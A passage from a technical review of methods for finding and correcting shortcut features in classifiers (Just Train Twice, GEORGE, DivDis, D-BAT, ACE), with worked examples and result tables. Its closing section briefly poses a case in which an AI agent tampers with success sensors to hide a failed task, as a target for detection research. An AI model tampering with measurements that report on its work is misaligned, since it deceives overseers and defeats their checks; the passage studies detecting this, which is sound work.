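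Mulchandani and Kim delete the hardest training examples in each class, which improved results on CelebA with glasses and on a task where snow and trees made the network mistake dog sleds for skis. Just Train Twice instead gives the hardest examples more weight. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is strong, the hardest examples mostly lack it, so Mulchandani and Kim needed group labels to decide what to delete. Whether to delete or emphasise hard examples therefore depends on the strength of the shortcut, which a practitioner without annotations doesn't know.

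The deletion also has to come before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained a network on data that included a rare shortcut, then deleted the examples containing the shortcut and continued training for 70 epochs. On all three datasets, the network relied on the shortcut about as much as before.

### What the error set contains

A network that learns the core feature first makes its early errors on difficult, ambiguous and mislabelled examples. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) describes the examples with the highest error scores as "often noisy or difficult". It found that keeping them in a reduced training set did no harm when enough data remained, but this doesn't show that counting each of them 50 times would also be harmless.

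To see what upweighting does, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of birds, split evenly between two classes. In 50 of them (5 per cent), the background suggests the wrong class. Annotators have also mislabelled 50 pictures at random, 48 with a usual background and 2 with a misleading one.

A first model that has learned only the background makes 96 errors, 48 on correctly labelled birds with misleading backgrounds and 48 on mislabelled birds with usual ones. A first model that has learned only the bird makes 50 errors, all on mislabelled birds. The table shows how well each feature predicts the recorded label once each error counts ten times.

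| Training data (invented numbers) | Bird matches label | Background matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 90.4% |
| Upweighted, first model learned the background | 74.1% | 48.5% |
| Upweighted, first model learned the bird | 65.5% | 63.6% |

If the first model learned the background, upweighting works because the background no longer predicts the label, while the bird still does, even though wrong labels now carry 26 per cent of the weight. If it learned the bird, wrong labels carry 34 per cent of the weight, and the bird's advantage over the background shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.9.

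With a weight above 19, the 50 wrong labels would outweigh the 950 correct ones, and a classifier that reversed every answer would fit the weighted data better than a correct one. Liu and colleagues used weights of 50 and 100 on their image datasets. Real error sets also contain difficult pictures with correct labels, which reduce the wrong labels' share of the weight. If the bird model also missed 50 such pictures, a weight of 20 would give wrong labels 34 per cent of the total weight instead of 51. But difficult pictures can also mislead a classifier. This probably happened on Hard Domino, where upweighting the examples with the highest losses produced a classifier that was wrong more often than right.

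When Ye and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels in Waterbirds from 0 to 10 per cent, worst-group accuracy fell from 95.0 to 87.6 per cent for standard training and from 93.3 to 78.6 per cent for Just Train Twice. In both cases they retrained the last layer on balanced data and defined the groups by background alone, so these figures aren't comparable with the usual worst-group accuracies. Landbirds make up 77.8 per cent of the test images on either background, so with 10 per cent of labels flipped, Just Train Twice scored less than a percentage point above a classifier that always answers "landbird".

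Tuning on an unbiased validation set can limit the damage. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* simulated the worst case by giving its method the digit labels instead of the colours, at a correlation strength of 99.5 per cent. Accuracy was 72.25 per cent, almost the same as for standard training, because the tuning had effectively switched off the harmful part of the method. With random groups, accuracy fell to 66.68 per cent.

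### Measuring which feature comes first

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, come closest to measuring the relative ease of the two features on the standard benchmarks. For a network with neural tangent kernel $K$ and a vector $g$ that gives each example a label of plus or minus one, they define availability as

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

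where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the kernel. The value is high if training on one example mostly helps with others that have the same label, so that the network learns the labelling quickly. On digits with a colour or a patch as the shortcut, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels. The network's test predictions also matched the shortcut better than the truth, but only early in training.

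On Waterbirds and CelebA the shortcut again had higher availability, but this result is much weaker than it looks. For Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues based the shortcut label on what a trained network predicted for most images in each group, not on the background, so only waterbirds on water were labelled "waterbird". This label differs from the truth only for the 56 waterbirds on land, or about six of the 500 images in a typical sample. The average difference in availability was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045 over five runs.

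Class imbalance could explain a difference of that size. The shortcut labels contain slightly fewer waterbirds, which brings them closer to a constant answer, which is usually easy to learn. If the constant answer were the kernel's dominant direction, the imbalance alone could create a difference of up to about 0.026.

A more direct measurement would use natural datasets with annotations for both features. Researchers would train one network to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, using a sample in which the two are uncorrelated, and count the steps each needs to reach the same accuracy. The architecture, optimiser and objective should match those of the identification model, since all three can affect the outcome. A further run on the original data would show whether the network at some point has learned the shortcut but little of the core feature.

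The choice of datasets would matter as much as the procedure. Researchers tend to annotate a shortcut after it has harmed a classifier, so a fair sample would also have to include datasets with correlations that nobody noticed because they did no harm.

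## Shortcuts that clustering cannot recover

A network can learn a shortcut early without separating its examples into clusters by the shortcut's value. Methods that infer groups by clustering need those clusters to exist in the embedding they use, which is the list of numbers that one of the network's layers computes for each example. SPARE clusters the network's outputs, while most other methods use the layer just before the output.

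Clustering can miss a shortcut even when a linear classifier can predict it from the embedding. The classifier learns the relevant direction from labelled examples. Without those labels, a clustering method groups examples by whatever variation is largest, which may not come from the shortcut. Researchers often treat linear recoverability as if it were enough for clustering.

### How GEORGE works

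Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE for a broader problem than shortcuts. A class may contain unlabelled subclasses, and a classifier may do badly on some of them. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Take each training example's embedding from the layer before the output.
3. Reduce the embedding to one or two numbers. One option is UMAP, a general technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The other is the "loss component", which measures how far an example lies on the right or wrong side of the boundary between the classes.
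4. Cluster the examples within each class, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. If UMAP supplied the numbers, also split each cluster into five and keep any piece that scores better than its points did before.
5. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

GEORGE needs no group labels, even for validation, because it selects the final model by its accuracy on the worst validation cluster.

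Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a network does worse on one subclass of a class than on another, the two must be separable to some degree. The network's prediction depends only on the embedding, so it would classify both subclasses equally well if their embeddings had identical distributions. In their example, a class has two subclasses of equal size, with training accuracies of 90 and 60 per cent, so 80 per cent of the errors come from the second. The argument is correct, but it guarantees only that the subclasses differ somewhat in the direction that determines the output. There may be no gap between them for a clustering method to find.

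### What the clusters contained

GEORGE's most convincing discovery was in ISIC, a real medical dataset of photographs of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant. About half the benign images include a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. The clusters separated images with and without patches almost perfectly. In 70 per cent of runs, clustering also isolated a group of benign lesions that mostly needed a biopsy to diagnose, a distinction the researchers had not specified in advance. However, group DRO did not improve performance on either hard group, even with true patch labels.

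The next table shows how well the best-matching cluster fitted each hidden group. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster. GEORGE reached at least these values in every run, except for the digit 8, where it reached them in 80 per cent of runs.

| Hidden group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
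| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Digit 8, made rare on purpose | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using pretrained embeddings | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

On Waterbirds, the cluster that best matches waterbirds on land would contain about 51 of the 56 such pictures, along with about 217 of waterbirds on water. If Group DRO put half its weight on this cluster and half on the corresponding one for landbirds, waterbirds would still make up 71 per cent of the pictures on water, and landbirds 78 per cent of those on land. The background would still help predict the type of bird, though less than in the original data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent.

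These results are weaker evidence about clustering than they appear. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered only the loss component, which is a single number per image. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this is essentially the same as picking the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. On these benchmarks, GEORGE therefore worked much like Just Train Twice, which also used a strongly regularised first network on Waterbirds.

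On CelebA, the clusters failed to identify men and women in either class. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent. Group DRO reached 89.3 per cent with the true groups, and it did better than GEORGE even with randomly chosen groups. Sohoni and colleagues then clustered embeddings from BiT, an existing network pretrained on a very large image collection. Among people who weren't blond, these clusters separated men from women with about 95 per cent accuracy, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3 per cent.

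A practitioner without group labels would not have known to make that change. The BiT embeddings had lower silhouette scores than the ordinary ones on every dataset, including CelebA, so anyone following GEORGE's criterion would have rejected them. They were also worse for the other tasks, and clustering them on the digits never produced a separate cluster for the 8s.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports more favourable evidence from CelebA. In the full embeddings of a standard hair-colour classifier, clusters tended to follow attributes such as gender, age and beards. This doesn't contradict GEORGE's failure, since GEORGE kept only one direction of the embedding. But the finding comes from a two-dimensional plot of a random subset of images, and beards and gender overlap so much that the plot can't show which of them a cluster follows.

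### A shortcut with no difference in means

A simple example shows how clustering can fail even when the data contain perfectly clean groups. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and the shortcut is the sign of their product:

$$a=\mathrm{sign}(uv).$$

For instance, one hospital might put a metal marker on the left of bright X-rays and on the right of dark ones, while another does the reverse. Brightness and the marker's position together identify the hospital, but neither does alone.

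Take 1,000 examples of one class, of which 95 per cent have the usual shortcut value:

| $u$ | $v$ | Shortcut $a$ | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1 | Majority | 475 |
| −2 | −1 | +1 | Majority | 475 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | Minority | 25 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | Minority | 25 |

Both groups have a mean of (0, 0). A straight line can cut off one of the two minority corners, but it can't separate both from the majority. On a sample with equally many examples from each corner, the best linear classifier would therefore be 75 per cent accurate.

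Two-means clustering chooses the two centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Here it splits the data by the sign of $u$, the coordinate with the larger spread. Each cluster holds 475 majority and 25 minority examples, so the minority share is 5 per cent in both, the same as in the whole class. Any weighting of these clusters therefore leaves the shortcut as common within the class as before.

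With four clusters, each corner gets its own cluster and the minority is easy to upweight, but the method has to choose that number. If each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average silhouette score is about 0.88 for two clusters and 0.82 for four, so the usual criterion selects the useless two-cluster split. GEORGE's extra splitting step would probably separate the minority corners here, because they score much better as separate clusters than as parts of larger ones. But GEORGE skips that step when it uses only the loss component, as it did on Waterbirds and CelebA.

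Adding too many clusters can lower worst-group accuracy. When Sohoni and colleagues fixed the number of clusters per class on their digit task, worst-group accuracy was 95.0 per cent with 2, 96.3 with 5, 94.4 with 25 and 90.8 with 100, as the clusters became fragmented and less meaningful. Adding clusters is also less reliable if $u$ and $v$ vary continuously around zero, because there are then no gaps between the corners and nothing forces the clusters' boundaries to follow the lines where the shortcut changes value.

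A non-linear method could add the product $uv$ as a third coordinate. A linear classifier could then recover the shortcut, since the product is 2 for the majority and −2 for the minority. Two-means clustering would still split by $u$, because $u$ divides the class in half while the product is −2 for only 5 per cent of examples. The product would have to be multiplied by about 2.5 before splitting by the shortcut gave the smaller total distance. So clustering can fail to find an attribute that a linear classifier can recover perfectly.

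Sohoni and colleagues' argument about separability implies that the sign-product problem can arise only in some cases. A network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so if the network relies on the sign of $uv$, that layer must contain a direction that carries information about it. The sign-product shortcut can therefore stay hidden from clustering only if the first model doesn't use it and the final model does. This can happen, for example, when the practitioner stops training the first model early or clusters embeddings from a frozen, pretrained network.

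A product is also usually harder to learn than a single coordinate, so by the defenders' reasoning this shortcut would do harm only if the core feature were even harder to learn. This is the case in the parity data of Qiu, Kuang and Goel, where the shortcut is a product of 4 entries and the core feature is a product of 10. A more common danger is probably a shortcut that the network does represent but that accounts for less of the variation than a harmless feature, such as a bird's species or a face's pose.

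### Distance from the class centre

*Let Samples Speak* explicitly assumes a dominant shortcut and calls this the "strong spurious assumption". It computes the average embedding of each class, without searching for clusters, and marks an example as minority if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. For example, if circles are mostly red and stars are mostly purple, a purple circle would be closer to the stars' average if colour dominates the embedding.

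The paper proves that this works in a simple model. Each example has a core coordinate $y=\pm1$ and a shortcut coordinate $Ba$, where $a=\pm1$ matches $y$ with probability $\rho$. The two class centres are then at

$$\big((2\rho-1)B,\,1\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(-(2\rho-1)B,\,-1\big).$$

A minority example lies closer to the wrong centre exactly when

$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

Here $B^2$ is the squared strength of the shortcut relative to the core feature. The theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives the same condition for the shortcut to be learned first, if squared length measures strength. A method based on distances in a trained network can therefore require the shortcut to have the same advantage as a method based on early errors does. The examples nearer to the wrong class centre are the errors of a classifier that picks the nearest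 centre.

The proof relies on the shortcut shifting the mean of the embedding. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the shortcut moves the centre of a bell curve up or down. The sign-product shortcut doesn't shift the mean. If the other class mirrors the one in the example, so that most of its products are negative, both class centres are at zero in these coordinates and distances to them don't depend on the shortcut.

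After marking the minority, *Let Samples Speak* averages the majority and minority centres with equal weight, which cancels the shortcut. It then learns to rescale each coordinate of the embedding so that examples move towards this corrected centre, and retrains the classifier. The table compares worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Standard training | *Let Samples Speak* | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
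| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, replacing the inferred groups with random examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.1 to 74.0 per cent, so the groups carry information. With the usual roles swapped on CelebA, so that gender was the target and hair colour the shortcut, standard training already reached 90.6 per cent worst-group accuracy. The method raised this to 92.4 per cent but lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points. The paper acknowledges that the method may not suit weaker biases.

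### When removing the shortcut changes the answer

The smallest gain in that table is on MultiNLI. Qiu, Kuang and Goel point out that deleting a negation word there can change the correct label. For example, "The shop never opens on Sundays" contradicts "The shop opens on Sundays", but deleting "never" makes the two sentences identical, so the first then follows from the second. Replacing the forest behind a bird with water, by contrast, doesn't change the bird's correct label.

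Attributes are entangled when changing one also changes the other. In MultiNLI, negation misleads a network that treats it as sufficient evidence of contradiction, but it also contributes to the meaning that determines the label. A cluster of sentences containing "never" would therefore be based partly on a feature relevant to the label. Upweighting rare combinations of negation and label could still help, because it leaves the sentences intact. Removing the direction that separates the cluster from the rest, or shrinking it as *Let Samples Speak* does, could discard information that the classifier needs.

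Entanglement may not be the main reason for the small gain, because Bell and colleagues found that negation adds little to the difficulty of MultiNLI's worst group.

Some entanglement comes from the network rather than the task. *Deep Attention Reweighting* examined images that place a handwritten digit, the shortcut, next to a photographed object. In the network's later layers, the same channels responded to both, but at different locations in the image. The network then averaged each channel over all locations, which mixed the two features in the final embedding. The paper replaces this plain average with one that learns which locations to emphasise. Clustering before the averaging might recover a shortcut that clustering the final embedding would miss.

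### Bringing in outside knowledge

Several recent methods use a model that connects images with language instead of relying on the geometry of the embedding. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, ask the user for a category broader than the labels, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. Their method, SupER, uses the pretrained model CLIP to find the parts of an image that match this word. It trains one set of internal features to attend to those parts and another to attend to the rest, then predicts from the first set alone. The word specifies whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds, and Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels cannot supply this kind of information.

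SupER reached 84.4 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 64.9 for standard training and 86.4 for Just Train Twice. The small deficit to Just Train Twice may not mean much, because a network trained and tested on birds with the backgrounds removed scored only 85.6 per cent, and Liu, Liu and colleagues suspect that methods above this level have overfitted the benchmark. SupER's accuracy also depends on the word used for guidance. On a dataset of dog pictures, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average. Because the guidance works by location, it would presumably help less with negation, or with any shortcut that occupies the same pixels as the core feature.

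Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, let a captioning model propose the attributes. It describes each training image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives. For each class $c$ and attribute $a$, they compare the classifier's accuracy $M$ on images of that class with and without the attribute:

$$\gamma(a,c)=\tanh\left|\log\frac{M(c,\text{with }a)}{M(c,\text{without }a)}\right|.$$

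An attribute that lowers accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent gets a score of 0.43, and one that does not change accuracy gets zero. The method represents each image as a list of its attributes' scores and clusters these lists instead of the embeddings. On Waterbirds, the highest-scoring words for landbirds included "pool", "boat" and "beach", and those for waterbirds included "forest" and "tree".

Without group labels, the method reached 87.3 per cent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 81.2 per cent on the worst group of CelebA. However, it computes each attribute's score from the first network's accuracy on the training images, so every attribute would score zero if that network classified all of them correctly. The method could also miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of attributes. In the sign-product example, the shortcut is equally common whether $u$ is positive or negative,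 so a word for $u$ alone needn't be associated with any difference in accuracy.

An earlier method depends more directly on the embedding. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) starts from a list of named concepts and uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of each. It fits a linear classifier to find each concept's direction in the embedding, then flags concepts whose influence on a class varies between clusters of training images. The names make the result easier to inspect, but the method works only if a linear classifier can recover the concept from the embedding and the concept's influence differs between clusters.

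### A test with probes

Researchers could find out why clustering fails by training probes, small classifiers that predict a known attribute from a network's representation. They would need datasets with annotated shortcuts, including text and artificial cases such as the sign product. For each dataset, they would freeze the first model at the point of clustering and, within each class, train linear and non-linear probes to predict the shortcut from the same values the method clusters.

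The probes need balanced samples, since a probe that always predicted water would be right for 95 per cent of waterbirds. They also need to be scored on images they weren't trained on, because a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, enough for a linear probe to separate 56 waterbirds on land from 56 on water by memorizing them.

If the linear probe succeeds but the clusters don't match the shortcut, the representation contains the shortcut and the clustering method failed to recover it. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the representation encodes the shortcut non-linearly, as with the sign product. If both probes fail, the first model has probably discarded the shortcut or not yet learned it, and a different clustering method is unlikely to help. Repeating the probes on the final model would show whether it had learned a shortcut that the first model lacked.

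## When minority groups are absent from the training data

Deleting the 240 minority pictures from the Waterbirds training set would leave the background perfectly correlated with the type of bird. Group inference would then have no minority examples to find, however early the network learned the background. Any errors the network made would come from unusual or unclear pictures, and no weighting of the examples could make the background less predictive.

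Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues point out in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both fail when the training data contains no minority groups, because both need examples that the first model gets wrong. True group labels wouldn't help much either, because the only groups left are the two classes.

A shortcut that matches every training label does not always do harm. In the stacked images of Murali and colleagues, networks largely ignored such a shortcut when it was harder to learn than the core feature. When the shortcut is easier, a practitioner needs information that the labelled data don't contain. Several methods try to get it from unlabelled examples where the two features point to different labels, such as pictures of waterbirds on land.

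### Training classifiers to differ

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, don't try to find the right classifier from the training data alone. Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers that fit the labelled data and uses a few extra labels to choose between them:

1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more heads, which are small output layers that each make their own prediction.
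2. Train every head to predict the labels of the labelled examples.
3. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples.
4. Label a few of the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The third step minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

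Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$ on an unlabelled example. The formula compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. It is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. An optional term keeps each head's predicted class proportions close to expected values, so that a head can't become independent by making the same prediction for every unlabelled example.

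Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because two heads can disagree on everything and still use the same feature. If one head follows the background and the other always gives the opposite answer, each prediction determines the other. With equally common classes, the mutual information between the two heads' predictions is log 2, or about 0.69, the same as for two identical heads.

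To test the method, Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training sets of three benchmarks and used the original validation sets as unlabelled data. For CelebA, they replaced hair colour and gender with new pairs of attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training data with complete correlation | Guessing | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
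|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth (shortcut: lipstick) | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, "attractive" (shortcut: smiling) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Just Train Twice beat standard training in three of the four cases, although it had no minority examples to find. On Waterbirds this wasn't much of an improvement, because its average accuracy fell from 60.5 to 44.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing. (The paper also prints a second set of Just Train Twice results for CelebA, apparently shifted by one column.)

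The comparison gives DivDis an advantage, because it was the only method in the table that used unlabelled examples in which the correlation was not complete, along with labels for 16 of them. A fairer test gave two other methods labelled examples from the new distribution. One method added them to the training set, and the other retrained the last layer on them. DivDis performed better with 4 labels than either method did with 128.

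Choosing the better classifier would not have been enough without training the classifiers to differ. Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, chose the better one in the same way, and got a worst-group accuracy of 36.0 per cent.

DivDis also had failures. On a third CelebA task, where the target was wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, it reached 67.1 per cent, below both standard training (71.9) and Group DRO (83.7). On the ordinary CelebA task, where minority examples are available, it reached 55.0 per cent, compared with 81.1 for Just Train Twice. It is therefore a poor substitute for group inference when the training data contains minority examples to upweight.

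The chest X-rays with drains test DivDis on a natural shortcut. DivDis slightly raised the AUC for patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737. For this result, Lee and colleagues selected unlabelled images so that half of them showed a drain, which requires someone to have recorded which images show one.

### Disagreement on each example

Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another. The first receives standard training. The second fits the same labels but pays a penalty on every unlabelled example where it is likely to agree with the first:

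$$-\log\big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\big).$$

Here $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first network assigns to class 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a picture showing a waterbird. The penalty is 1.71 if the second network also assigns 0.9, and 0.20 if it assigns 0.1.

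Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a small case where two features match the label in all the training data and the first network uses only one of them. The second network then uses only the other feature, provided the unlabelled data contain new combinations of the features.

D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3 to 90.2 per cent on digits with a fixed colour for each digit, from 52.9 to 94.8 per cent on clothing stacked with digits, and from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent on cars and trucks stacked with digits. The unlabelled images in these experiments came from the same distribution as the test images. When the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks, accuracy was 89.0 per cent for clothing and 58.0 per cent for vehicles.

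The second network can sometimes avoid the penalty without learning a new feature. Suppose the unlabelled pictures look different from the labelled ones, perhaps because they came from another camera. The second network could follow the background on the old camera's pictures and reverse its answer on the new camera's. It would then fit every label and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled picture. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature. Larger networks needed a smaller penalty for this reason, and the researchers chose penalty weights ranging from 1 down to one millionth.

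### Sensitivity to the unlabelled data

DivDis and D-BAT need different unlabelled data. The table compares a perfect bird classifier with a perfect background classifier on three sets of pictures, assuming the classes are equally common.

| Unlabelled pictures | Share on which the two disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Majority groups only | 0% | 0.69 |
| All four groups equally | 50% | 0 |
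| Minority groups only | 100% | 0.69 |

DivDis minimises mutual information, so a pair of classifiers in which one uses the shortcut and the other uses the core feature is ideal for it only when the four groups are equally common. D-BAT rewards disagreement, so the same pair is ideal for it only when the shortcut and the core feature conflict in every picture. Pagliardini and colleagues used an example of this second case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. But the Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, which suits DivDis.

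*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) proved this difference for linear classifiers in two dimensions and confirmed it on images of vehicles stacked with digits. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data moved away from the mixture that best suited a method. Adjusting the weight of the loss or adding more classifiers didn't make up for the fall. D-BAT can still work on data that don't suit it, as it did in its own experiments, where the digits in the unlabelled images were random and so conflicted with the clothing only about half the time.

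### Sensitivity to the network

The choice of network also mattered. Benoit and colleagues tested several architectures and pretraining methods, assuming that the practitioner would pick the best of the resulting classifiers. Even so, switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. On the fully correlated Waterbirds, the second-best network reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 per cent with D-BAT and 49.4 per cent with DivDis. No network was best on both datasets they tried, and the one with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did badly on both.

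More classifiers did not close the gap. With five instead of two, D-BAT stayed at 57.1 per cent and DivDis scored 48.4. But Lee and colleagues found that more heads helped on images made of four blocks, each with its own feature that matched the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent and on clothing from 62.5 to 66.1. On the most difficult block, a photograph of a vehicle, it rose only from 51.5 to 53.4. Guessing gives 50, and a network trained for that feature reached 68.7. More heads can evidently help when there are more features to separate, but they may still miss a difficult core feature.

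Benoit and colleagues also proved that a diverse set of classifiers needn't contain a good one. For example, with four unlabelled pictures and seven classifiers, six of the classifiers could each get a different pair of pictures right, and the seventh could get none right. Any two of them would agree on at most two of the four pictures, so the set would be as diverse as the definition requires, but no classifier would be right more than half the time. A flexible network could represent all seven and still fit the labelled data. DivDis and D-BAT succeed in practice because their networks are more likely to learn some of the possible classifiers than others, and these sometimes include the one people want.

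In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled data the same and changed only the unlabelled data. They built the labelled set so that two artificial shortcuts matched every label. One suited a simple fully connected network, and the other suited a ResNet-18. D-BAT's accuracy was as follows:

| Shortcut that always disagrees with the label in the unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
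|---|---|---|
| The one that suits the fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that suits ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The other shortcut was uncorrelated with the label in each case. D-BAT worked well only when the unlabelled data contradicted the shortcut that its first network preferred. A practitioner who doesn't know which shortcut the network prefers can't check whether the data contradict it.

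### When the unlabelled data have the same skew

Unlabelled data often come from the same source as the labelled data, so they may also lack minority groups. If they contain only majority groups, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background agree on every picture. Forcing two classifiers to disagree then pushes at least one of them away from both features. Benoit and colleagues report that DivDis and D-BAT both fall to chance as the share of minority examples in the unlabelled data approaches zero.

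*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) gets its variety from the inputs instead. One network receives only the edges in a picture, and the other receives only small patches, which reveal colour and texture but little overall shape. In co-training, each network labels the unlabelled pictures it is most confident about, both train on the combined labels, and the process repeats with more pictures each time. A standard network then learns from the final labels.

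The task was to predict gender on CelebA from labelled pictures that showed only blond women and non-blond men. One run used unlabelled pictures in which hair colour and gender were independent, and the other used 2,000 pictures of blond women and 2,000 of non-blond men. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Network | Labelled data only | Co-training, balanced unlabelled data | Co-training, skewed unlabelled data |
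|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | 80.9% | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| Small patches only | 69.4% | 91.4% | 76.5% |
| Standard network | 67.1% | 92.0% | 78.5% |

With skewed data, the patch network's gain shrank from 22 points to 7. Some gain remained because the edge network gets no information about hair colour, so its mistakes on the unlabelled pictures are unrelated to hair colour and make it a less accurate predictor for the patch network. But the edge network alone scored 80.9 per cent without any unlabelled data, which is more than the final standard network scored with skewed data. Much of the benefit therefore comes from Jain and colleagues choosing a network that can't use the shortcut, and that choice requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

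### Disagreeing only on some examples

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the problem of unknown mixtures. Their method, ACE, has two heads that fit the labelled data. In each batch of unlabelled examples, it does the following:

1. For each example, it multiplies the probability that the first head gives to class 0 by the probability that the second gives to class 1. It does the same with the classes reversed.
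2. It picks the $k$ examples with the highest product in each direction.
3. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples, and leaves the rest alone.

For the first direction, the loss is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in \mathrm{top}\,k}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big],$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two heads. The user sets $k$ through a lower bound on the share of examples where the two features indicate different labels. With 64 unlabelled examples in a batch and a lower bound of 0.5, ACE picks 16 in each direction. On datasets with unequal groups, it ranks both directions together.

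This loss doesn't penalise the heads for agreeing on an ordinary waterbird on water. Daniels and colleagues prove that a correct pair of classifiers minimises it whenever the lower bound holds for each direction. A correct pair minimises D-BAT's loss only if the features disagree on every example, and DivDis's only if they are independent. The guarantee is modest, since other pairs may reach the same minimum and standard training satisfies it trivially.

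On six datasets with complete correlation, Daniels and colleagues varied the share of disagreement in the unlabelled data from 10 to 100 per cent. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best when the share was 10 per cent. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at shares of 50 per cent and above but poorly below that. ACE therefore works across a wider range of mixtures than the earlier methods, but the user has to choose the bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on held-out data starts to increase. This signal was strong on artificial images and moderate on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they admit that they set the threshold knowing the true share and the test results.

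They also tested ordinary Waterbirds, where 5 per cent of the training examples are exceptions. ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9 per cent, compared with 67.7 for DivDis, 33.1 for D-BAT and 51.1 for standard training. Liu and colleagues got 86.7 per cent with Just Train Twice on the same dataset, though they used annotated validation data. Upweighting exceptions still seems to work better when the training data contains them.

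### Tampered measurements

In one application of ACE, complete correlation arises by design. Suppose an AI agent carries out a task and several sensors measure whether it succeeded. A language model learns to predict the outcome from cases where the measurements are known to be accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are positive" match perfectly in its training data. If an agent later tampers with the sensors to hide a failure, all the measurements can be positive even though the outcome is bad.

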